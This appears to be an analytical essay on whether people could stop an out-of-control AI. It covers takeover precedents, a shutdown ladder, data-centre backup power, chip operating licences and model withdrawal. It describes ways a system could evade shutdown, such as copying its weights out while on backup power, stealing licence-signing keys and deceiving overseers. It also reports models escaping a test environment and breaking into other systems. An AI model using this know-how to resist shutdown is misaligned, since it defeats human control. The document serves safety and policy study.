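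A British fleet arrived in June 1840. Under the treaty that ended the war in 1842, China ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports and paid 21 million silver dollars, including 6 million for the opium. Hot Air's *China is a paper dragon* (2021) relays Beckley's explanation that China lost because most of its troops were occupied with controlling banditry and suppressing local uprisings, which averaged 25 a year. Its army of 800,000 was far larger than Britain's.

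Lin controlled the merchants' food and warehouses, but not the poppy fields in India or the Royal Navy. When he ended the contest over trade at Canton, Britain started a war in which China was the weaker side. The loss from exiting, c in the earlier formulas, turned out to include that war. A country that shut down an AI system could face the same problem if a more powerful state or company wanted the system to keep running, even if the system itself didn't resist.

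The conquests of Mexico and Peru came closer to pitting a capable few against a much larger society. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) uses them to argue that an AI system could take over the world from a small base. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. The emperor received him in Tenochtitlan, the island capital of more than 200,000 people. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him.

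In 1520 the inhabitants of Tenochtitlan rose and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. If they had killed all of them, this would have been a successful exit, at least for a time, but the survivors found shelter in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs. The following May, Cortés began the final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Denial also worked for the attackers. They cut the aqueduct that brought drinking water to Tenochtitlan and blockaded the lake around it, and the city fell in August.

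Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited the Inca emperor to a meeting, killed his retinue and took him prisoner. This removed the person who could have ordered Pizarro's destruction. The emperor's remaining forces nearby retreated. Kokotajlo suggests that the new weapons confused them and that they feared for the emperor's life. A later ruler, Manco Inca, escaped from Spanish control and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the capital. By then the Spaniards had local allies and a position to defend.

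Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with technology and cunning that are better, but not vastly better, than its opponents'. He thinks much of the conquistadors' cunning came from experience. Pizarro's plan resembled Cortés's, while the Incas had never met such an enemy. He therefore thinks an AI takeover might look more like a war between groups of people, some with AI advisers that end up in charge, than a war between people and robots.

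Several readers objected that disease mattered more. Smallpox had probably killed the previous Inca emperor and set off the civil war that Pizarro found on arrival, and it swept through Mexico before the final assault on Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. The objection still weakens the claim that a small advantage was enough. Even after losing nine people in ten, the Incas would have vastly outnumbered Pizarro's 168 soldiers, but an epidemic that also kills rulers and commanders may destroy much more than nine-tenths of a society's ability to act together.

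Neither the Aztec nor the Inca empire used its greater numbers at the start. Cortés and Pizarro each marched inland with a force that a determined army could probably have overwhelmed, but the rulers let them come close because they misjudged what the Spanish intended. For most of that time, the rulers could have ended the contest but saw no reason to. When the people of Tenochtitlan did attack, enough of the Spanish force survived to return.

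Kokotajlo's third case is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who succeeded without help from plague or civil war. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, yet he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons. However, holding ports is a smaller achievement than conquering empires, and it relied on the better ships that Portugal could send.

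### How far the comparison reaches

None of these wars tested a large difference in intelligence. The sides differed in armies, wealth, weapons and experience, but the commanders on both sides were human. Cortés may have been a better strategist than his opponents, but nothing suggests a gap like the one between an amateur chess player and Stockfish. The wars are therefore better evidence about whether an exit can overcome a disadvantage in force than about whether it can overcome one in foresight. The Spanish conquests are the most direct evidence on foresight, and they are discouraging for the weaker side.

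They also differ from Algeria and Vietnam in that the invaders did not go home. Cortés destroyed his own ships so that his men couldn't retreat. An opponent with nowhere to go will not leave when its losses mount, so the weaker side cannot win by endurance and must rely on denial or destruction.

The remembered cases are also a poor guide to how often this works. Kokotajlo denies having picked only successes, and notes that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But he found Afonso by looking for a third example like Cortés and Pizarro. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. The conquistador Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have reached Mexico alive.

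Arreguín-Toft's list is broader, but it includes only conflicts that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. It therefore leaves out weaker sides that surrendered at once and strong states that decided against invading. The weaker sides in the table had generally chosen to fight, often because they had mountains, forests or a friendly border to retreat to. Overseers who find they need to stop a more capable system may not have had the chance to choose conditions that favor them.

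## Cutting electric power and network connections

Data centre operators spend heavily on equipment to keep the electricity on. In the Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether American authorities could stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting off its power. They found that no federal or state official could lawfully do so fast enough, and called disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

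Colgan and colleagues place a power cut last in a series of six steps because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Take it off the network and cancel its passwords and keys | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
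| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to cut off the site | Internet carriers, exchanges and the site's landlord | Many firms own the connections, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
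| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Cancelling a key can stop one agent without affecting anyone else, whereas disconnecting a building from the grid threatens every customer inside it. The more drastic step isn't necessarily more reliable, because a utility can open only the breaker outside and doesn't control the building's batteries and generators. The data centre's operator can turn those off along with the grid supply, and many computer rooms have an emergency button for this. The utility's help therefore matters most when nobody inside the building is able or willing to act.

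According to Colgan and colleagues, the grid becomes relevant if the developer won't act, if it can't, if the system has turned the developer's own monitoring and passwords against it, or if people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause any of these failures by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people responsible. Colgan and colleagues therefore describe all four occurring together as "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange", rather than something only bad luck could produce.

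### What happens when the grid supply fails

Most large data centres have two layers of backup power. When the grid voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the computers to batteries. The batteries usually last only minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Some sites replace the batteries with a flywheel, whose momentum keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

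*Incident Review*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids, explains that battery systems normally return to the grid by themselves after a brief dip in voltage, while someone usually has to switch a flywheel system back by hand. Some data centres move to backup power if they detect three dips within about a minute, and stay there until someone reconnects them.

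Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer who designs these systems, described the changeover to batteries in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. A switch operates in less than a sixtieth of a second, and the site "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". Owners set the equipment to react to small disturbances because switching to batteries costs almost nothing, while losing even one rack of servers is expensive. If a utility cut the power to stop an AI system, the equipment would switch the site to batteries, as it is designed to do when power is lost.

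Two recent events show how well the equipment works. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a part failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States. Automatic controls repeatedly tried to restore the line, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. Data centres cut their draw from the grid by about 1,500 megawatts, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors. NERC found that about 1,260 megawatts of this drop came at the third dip and lasted for hours.

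The other event took place in northern Virginia at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, after a conductor pulled free of its fitting, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, DC, called the resulting transfer to backup power the largest in its history. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts left the grid first, which raised its voltage and caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to leave. Total demand on PJM's system fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4 per cent. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the finding by PJM and the local utility, Dominion, that the customers returned their load to the grid within 30 minutes.

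The sites in these events disconnected themselves, and their owners could reconnect when they liked. The events show that data centres can keep computing for hours without the grid, but they don't show how long the sites could keep running if the authorities were trying to stop them. They also suggest that the grid can withstand an abrupt disconnection of this size. PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. Savalia notes NERC's warning that grid stability will be at greater risk as data centres grow and cluster together.

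How long a site can run on diesel depends on its tanks and deliveries. Many sites store enough for one to three days. A site using 100 megawatts burns about 640,000 litres a day, or nearly 20 road tankers, so police could cut off the backup power by stopping the trucks. Environmental rules set a much looser limit. e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators* reports that Virginia allows its dirtiest generators up to 500 hours of emergency running, or about three weeks.

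Even the half hour of backup power used in July 2026 could be too long. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which could be copied out of the building in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If overseers cut the power first, the system may be able to copy itself out while the backup power lasts. Cutting the network first lets it go on computing until the diesel runs out, but it cannot send anything as long as overseers have found every connection. The network cut is therefore more urgent, though it comes earlier in the series partly because it is less drastic.

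American authorities have so far planned to use backup generators to keep electricity flowing in an emergency. An order from the US energy secretary, quoted in a PJM notice, lets the grid operator direct data centres to run their generators as a last resort before it cuts off other customers. The Energy Department has counted more than 35 gigawatts of backup power at data centres and industrial sites.

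### Data centres with their own power plants

A growing number of sites don't rely on the grid for their normal supply either. *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on-site generation was changing from a backup into permanent infrastructure. A campus in Utah is installing 4 gigawatts of gas generators, more than the city of Austin's demand, according to New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026). A utility can't shut down such a site by opening a breaker.

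Utilities have sometimes encouraged this independence. The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning* reports that the utility Entergy told Amazon it would have to start taking the company's Mississippi data centres off the grid at peak times to protect other customers. Utilities do, then, plan to disconnect data centres when supplies are short, but a company that expects regular disconnection has good reason to make its sites able to run without the grid.

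A data centre that generates its own electricity still depends on outside supplies. Gas is bulky and few data centres could store much of it, so a gas-powered site may stop soon after someone closes a valve on the pipeline. It's easier to stop this way than a site with three days of diesel in its tanks. Nuclear reactors are harder to stop by cutting off their fuel because they usually run for 18 months or more between refuellings. New Labor Forum describes plans for a Texas data centre complex with four new reactors and three gas plants.

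By contrast, *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) describes a very large AI site with no backup generators or battery room. Its engineers expect the local grid to keep it running 99.99 per cent of the time, or all but about 53 minutes a year. Cutting the grid supply would stop this site almost immediately. Whether a power cut works thus depends on choices that owners make for commercial reasons, and overseers need to know about those choices in advance.

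New rules may provide some of this information. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC and PJM sent federal regulators separate proposals for large computing sites in November 2026. NERC designed its rules to keep the grid stable, but according to Savalia, its draft criteria would also register sites with a connected load of 20 megawatts or more, and planners are already asking for the settings of the sites' backup equipment. A list of such sites would help in an emergency, but it wouldn't include a single server with eight AI chips, which uses about 10 kilowatts and can run many open-weight models.

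### When a power cut would help

Colgan and colleagues argue for cutting power only when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that people can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented equipment in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new accounts for itself, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent.

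They chose a lesser emergency because officials facing a threat to civilisation might disregard the legal obstacles. In the lesser case, officials would have a strong reason to stop the machines but would still have to find someone with the authority to order it. Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to work if the system can establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They write that some agents already seem able to move quickly to almost any device.

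This may leave few cases in which a power cut is useful. An agent that can break into hundreds of organisations and hide this from its owner might also find somewhere else to run. The size of its weights, a shortage of suitable chips, or a monitor that detects a terabyte of data being sent out could still prevent it from moving. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a copy could run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could have trained it.

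Models have already shown part of the ability to move to other computers. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this in July 2026, and Anthropic then found three cases of its own models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations. To move, an agent would also have to copy out its weights and obtain chips that could run them. Still, a defender might have hoped that models would fail at breaking into someone else's computers.

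Copying is one of several ways a system can become hard to stop. When officials at the British foreign ministry asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug a dangerous AI, he listed six properties that could make this difficult: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism. A rapid system gains power before people can react, and an imperceptible one gains it without people noticing its power or its harmful aims. A robust system has spare parts or copies, so that no single failure stops it. People who depend on a system suffer if it stops and may oppose stopping it. A system can defend itself with weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection, and an expanding one makes copies or acquires resources faster than people can remove them.

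Any one of the items on Sourbut's list may be enough to make a system impossible to unplug in practice, whether or not the system wants to survive. Engineers make software robust because customers want it to keep working, and they installed backup generators long before anyone worried about rogue AI. Sourbut expected dependence to cause the earliest problems, and thought people's emotional attachment to AI systems might matter as much as their economic need for them.

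Governments can also come to depend on AI data centres. The US Justice Department intervened on the side of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a lawsuit over the gas turbines at one of the company's data centres. DiGangi (2026) reports in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Defense Department called the site critical to national security. The plant's fuel supply may be easy to cut, but the government that would have to cut it may be reluctant, since it has already told a court how much it needs the site.

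### Stopping AI everywhere at once

If an AI system has spread around the world, overseers can't visit every building it runs in. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) assumed that a rogue AI was already distributed globally and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat to human well-being or to the continuity of government. He examined three measures that one country could in principle take alone and at short notice: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs deployed against the rogue system.

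A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in wires and electronics. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them emit a burst of radio energy. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

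One explosion at that height would be in view of most of the United States, but the pulse is much stronger in some places than in others. Vermeer estimated that covering the contiguous United States at high field strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, or one for every area about the size of Georgia (at 50) or South Carolina (at 100). The rest of the world would be untouched. Some servers might survive inside metal enclosures, while the damage to the grid, hospitals and communications would hurt the people trying to recover. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack.

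Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but no one has a switch for all of it. It consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that exchange information about the routes they can offer for traffic. In January 2011 the Egyptian government took most of the country offline for five days by giving orders to a few internet providers. A global shutdown would require either compliance from companies in almost every country or an attack on the systems that connect the networks. Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses would stop most human users, but a program that had saved the addresses could still connect.

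Even a successful shutdown would only give people more time. It would stop the system from acting freely, but Gruetzemacher warns that if people restored the network before removing the threat, they would face the same problem again. People can't do without the internet indefinitely, so any dormant copies might only need to survive until people turned it back on.

The third measure is to fight AI with AI. Vermeer considered programs that would spread through networks and compete with the rogue system for computing power, and others that would hunt it down. The other two measures end the contest, but this one continues it with a machine in place of the weaker human player, so skill matters again. A program strong enough to win might also be hard to control, and a weaker one would probably lose.

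Vermeer concluded that none of the three measures was reliable and that all could do enormous collateral damage. This conclusion applies to a system that has already spread around the world. A government that acts while the system is still in one data centre has better options, including shutting it down on site.

### What AI still needs from people

According to Gruetzemacher, losing any one of five dependencies, such as power or factories, would prevent an AI system from operating worldwide, although it could survive locally or regionally with only some of them. People may therefore be able to stop a system from running the world even if they can't find its last copy.

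*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues that the larger an AI operation is, the more it depends on equipment that can't be hidden or moved quickly. A model can be copied and chips can be smuggled, but a site using hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, transformers and permits. The paper also suggests that energy controls may fail for different reasons from controls on software or chips, which makes them useful as an additional layer.

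Gruetzemacher thinks defenders should rely on physical and mathematical limits instead of trying to outsmart a superintelligent system. For example, power stations could have rapid-shutdown controls that only a person on site can operate, and autonomous machines could reject commands without a cryptographic key held in their hardware. He builds on work by Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater, who proposed forcing a system to use lines of attack with a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people, by closing off the others. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* says such defences would also protect against people who used a powerful AI to seize control.

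The physical limits are more dependable than the mathematical ones. However intelligent an AI is, it can't send a signal through a cable that someone has removed, or turn a handle without a hand or a motor. Most of the cryptography in use relies on the belief that certain problems are too hard to solve, and a more capable opponent might prove that belief wrong. But people operate the physical controls, and an opponent that can't turn the handle may persuade the person who can, or convince that person's superiors that the alarm is false.

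People could also stop an AI system by withholding the labour it needs. If everyone stopped working, sites running on diesel would lose power within days. Gas engines need fresh oil and spark plugs every few months, and the pipelines that feed them need attention too. The grid would probably fail much sooner than the data centres' own machinery, because operators have to balance supply and demand continuously and crews have to repair storm damage.

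The chips themselves could last much longer. In 2024 Meta described 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of these interruptions. If each of those faults had permanently disabled a chip, the site would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips a year and taken more than seven years to lose half. Software handled most of the interruptions, and only three required significant work by staff.

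A small system could therefore run for years without people if it had a lasting source of power. A server with eight AI chips needs about 10 kilowatts, which about 130 large solar panels and a battery could supply in a sunny place. Storms, dust or failed cooling fans might stop it much sooner. But overseers can't assume that a general withdrawal of labour would eliminate every copy, and it would harm people long before it harmed such a server.

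An AI system would find it far harder to grow without people than to survive without them. To grow, it would need machines that could repair substations, extract and refine metals, and build chip factories, as well as machines to repair those machines. Swapping a server in a tidy data centre is one of the easier jobs to automate, so the system would probably stop needing people for that first and for chip manufacturing much later. It could become independent sooner by stockpiling chips and spare parts while people were still willing to make them.

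People might also keep working for a system without knowing they should stop. In the example from Colgan and colleagues, the agent uses its owner's legitimate billing account, so the data centre's staff would have no obvious reason to stop maintaining its machines. Others might continue because the system paid them, or because their hospital or army relied on it. Cortés likewise took Tenochtitlan with the help of tens of thousands of local allies who had their own reasons to fight. People can use AI's dependence on human labour to shut it down only while enough of them know they need to and can agree to stop work together.

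## Locking chips and withdrawing models from use

Withdrawing labour works only if many people know that they should stop. Chip makers could instead make stopping the default by building chips that run only while someone keeps renewing their permission. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called this permission an operating licence, and later proposals have kept the name. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes that every high-performance chip made for AI data centres contain a security module, a protected circuit that blocks the chip unless it has an up-to-date licence key. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the keys, much as software companies issue product keys. Some of the technology is already widely used. An iPhone, for instance, contains hardware that stops people installing unauthorised applications.

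### How a licensed chip would work

The most detailed recent design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The check has five steps.

1. A security circuit on the chip generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever issues the licences.
2. If the issuer approves, it signs the number with a secret key and returns the result, which is the licence.
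3. The circuit checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the chip. The public key can verify a signature but can't produce one.
4. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds a fixed amount to a usage allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the circuit stops doing some small but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

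The random number changes every time, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a power cut, a licensed chip would therefore need a new licence to run again, while an ordinary chip would not.

Someone who owns the chips could try to cut the circuit out. Petrie proposes putting thousands of these circuits on each chip, each with its own small function, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the working parts alongside. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a per cent of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Petrie designed the system mainly to stop a secret private project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, and treats stopping a government with its own chip engineers as a more ambitious goal.

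An expired licence can limit a chip instead of shutting it down completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a version from 2025 in which the chip may continue at reduced capacity, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions. Either would make a shutdown less disruptive, and overseers might then be more willing to order one. But the issuer would have to be sure that a dangerous system couldn't do much with the capacity or actions still allowed.

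### Letting permission lapse

An ordinary off switch works only if the signal to stop arrives. Petrie points out that nobody can reliably send one to chips in unknown places, behind shielding and without an internet connection. Under the same conditions, a licensed chip stops by itself when its allowance runs out. Railways use the same principle in the dead man's handle, which brakes the train if the driver lets go.

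An AI system that cuts off its overseers' communications could keep them from using an off switch, but if its chips need licences from the overseers, it would stop running when no new licences arrived. The system also gains little by copying itself to another data centre with licensed chips, because every chip there needs its own licence, so overseers wouldn't have to find the copies to stop them.

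The chips would keep running until their licences expired. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that the issuer has time to repair a broken connection or send the licences by satellite or on a storage device. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley, speaking to Hall, proposed chips that need a message every minute. One-minute licences would stop a dangerous system within a minute of the last message, but a two-minute fault at the issuer would stop every AI service on licensed chips. With three-day licences, such a fault would rarely matter, but a dangerous system would have up to three days to act or to look for chips without locks.

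A lapsing permit protects overseers whom a system has silenced, but does much less for overseers it has deceived. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand security circuits each, and two licences per circuit per day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, so computers would have to sign them. If those computers renewed every licence by default, someone would have to order them to stop, as with an ordinary off switch. To avoid this, people would have to renew the issuer's own authority at intervals, for example by having several officials confirm each morning that the signing should continue, but a system that could mislead those officials would still get its licences.

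### Chips already in use and the wait for new ones

The most obvious objection is that data centres are already full of chips without locks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that manufacturers may be able to add licences to current chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. An issuer could deliver renewals on a physical drive. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware lock and still considers it the fastest option, but warns that a skilled physical attack on a single weak point could defeat it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that owners could avoid the lock more simply by declining to install the update.

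New chips with stronger locks would take time to make up most of the world's computing capacity. Luke Emberson and David Owen, whom Petrie cites, estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If every new Nvidia chip had a lock and no old chips were retired, half of that capacity would be locked after 10 months, because the new chips would then match the old ones in total computing power. If growth were slower, this would take longer.

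| Assumption | Half of capacity locked | 90% of capacity locked |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity doubles every 10 months | 10 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Capacity doubles every 2 years | 2 years | 6 years 8 months |
| No growth, and a fifth of the remaining old chips replaced each year | 3 years 1 month | 10 years 4 months |

The locks have to be engineered before they can be installed, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. If they started in January 2027 and computing capacity kept doubling every 10 months, half of it would have locks sometime between May 2029 and November 2031, assuming no manufacturing delays. CNAS recommended installing the mechanisms early, even if nobody planned to use them yet, so that they could support a quick response to a new threat.

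These percentages may overstate how useful the locks would be. When 90 per cent of capacity was locked, the remaining tenth would still equal all the capacity that existed when the first locked chip went on sale. If dangerous models were possible at that time, people would already have trained them on that much capacity. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which new chips don't reduce. Old chips would disappear only as they failed, owners scrapped them, or inspectors found them.

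### Built-in weaknesses and the people who hold the keys

Chip makers also worry that a lock would make their products less secure. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that chips should have neither kill switches nor back doors, because hackers could exploit them. CNAS had already responded to a version of this objection, arguing that an operating licence needs no secret access to a user's data because the chip only checks whether it has permission to run. In Petrie's main design, the chip contains no secret for an attacker to extract.

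This protects against spying better than against sabotage. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which would make this less likely but would also give a thief more places to look. An AI system running on the chips would want to keep them working, so it would try to steal the key and sign its own licences, or find a mathematical flaw that let it forge them. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of security circuit, including one that uses no cryptography and relies on a large store of secret bits shared with the issuer.

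Whoever holds the keys could also misuse them, for instance to shut down a competitor or a country that depends on imported chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that fixed rules that apply to everyone give their makers less arbitrary power than a licence gives the official who can refuse it. Sharing the key among several parties, such as five governments, also limits abuse, but it changes how easily the chips can be stopped.

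| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Governments an attacker must compromise to keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

The bottom row gives overseers the most reliable way to shut down an AI system, but it also lets any single government switch off everyone's chips. Few countries would agree to buy hardware on those terms. The top row protects buyers best but would be almost useless against an AI system that had one government on its side.

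### What US law has got to

American lawmakers have moved towards tracking chips and away from stopping them. In 2025 Reuters reported that Congressman Bill Foster planned a bill directing regulators to make rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed. The second requirement, which resembled an operating licence, is missing from the official summary of the Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible requirements.

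A later version goes further in this direction. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding it to the annual defence bill in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch". It also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so it would do little to help American officials stop a system in Virginia or Texas.

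The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected even to the tracking requirements, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100 chips. Nvidia has since taken a partial step of its own, saying on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

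By 4 December the bill was close to passing but was not yet law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval was needed, had agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the defence package. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, estimated from the March text that basic mechanisms might not be compulsory until a year after the bill passes, and stronger ones until about four years after. Rehman also objected that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a smuggler might have time to move the chips before an inspector came.

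A record of the locations of exported chips would still help overseers abroad, since they can't cut the power to a building they don't know about. It would also be a first step towards an agreement between countries to stop using the chips for certain purposes.

### An agreement to make a halt possible

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. They think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. China may be hard to persuade, since Beijing has objected even to the American export bills (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026).

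The plan relies on knowing where the chips are. Countries would use sales records, intelligence services, electricity data and informers to locate existing chips, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to these sites at first, though chips with tamper-resistant monitoring might later reduce the need for visits. If the coalition ordered a halt, its inspectors would already be at the sites holding most of the chips.

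The rules for training depend on the total number of arithmetic operations used. Training would be illegal above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and be unrestricted below 10²². Some models that already existed in 2025 exceeded the upper limit. For example, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The limit on chips fits these thresholds fairly well. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take roughly two years to reach the upper threshold but only about a week to reach the lower one. But better algorithms would weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could train a model that once needed 432. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict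 some AI research, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

One objection is that leaving the chips in existence would let a country abandon the agreement and resume training almost immediately. Scher and colleagues estimate that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them. Keeping the chips therefore works better as a pause than as a permanent exit. They chose this milder plan because it would let people keep using existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement to deal with defectors.

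A more serious limitation is that the agreement mainly controls training and would leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues say the halt must come before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Once such a model exists, inspectors would also have to control what people run on their chips, which would be much more intrusive. Every year without an agreement makes it more likely that such a model already exists.

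### Withdrawing a hosted model

Overseers can withdraw many models from use without any new hardware or treaty. Customers of a hosted model send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and never get the weights. When the servers stop accepting requests, every agent that depends on the model can no longer choose its next action.

Withdrawing a model stops less than one might expect. The developer's employees may keep using it, and programs it wrote for customers will still run. Rival developers may have trained models on its answers, a method called distillation, and can keep those models. A customer whose agent software works with several models can switch to another, perhaps within minutes. Switching may remove a danger that comes from the first model's aims, but if the danger comes from the task the customer set, another capable model may continue that task.

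Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

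This is the best evidence so far that officials can take a leading model away from its users, and that they are sometimes willing to. The withdrawal was also reversible, since Anthropic still had the weights and could restore the models after 19 days. Officials may find it easier to order a measure that they can undo. But Anthropic complied, and officials knew which company to call. They would have had much more trouble withdrawing a model that had copied itself elsewhere, or whose developer refused.

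### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. It can delete the file from its website and cancel the licence, but copies that others have already downloaded will still run, because they don't need to contact the developer. Users can also retrain their copies to remove safety features and publish the results under new names. The developer can't easily recall the model, because it usually doesn't know who has copies, and the people most likely to misuse them are the least likely to delete them if asked.

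Some capable models of this kind need little hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as an H100. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, anyone could legally keep enough unmonitored chips to run 16 copies of it.

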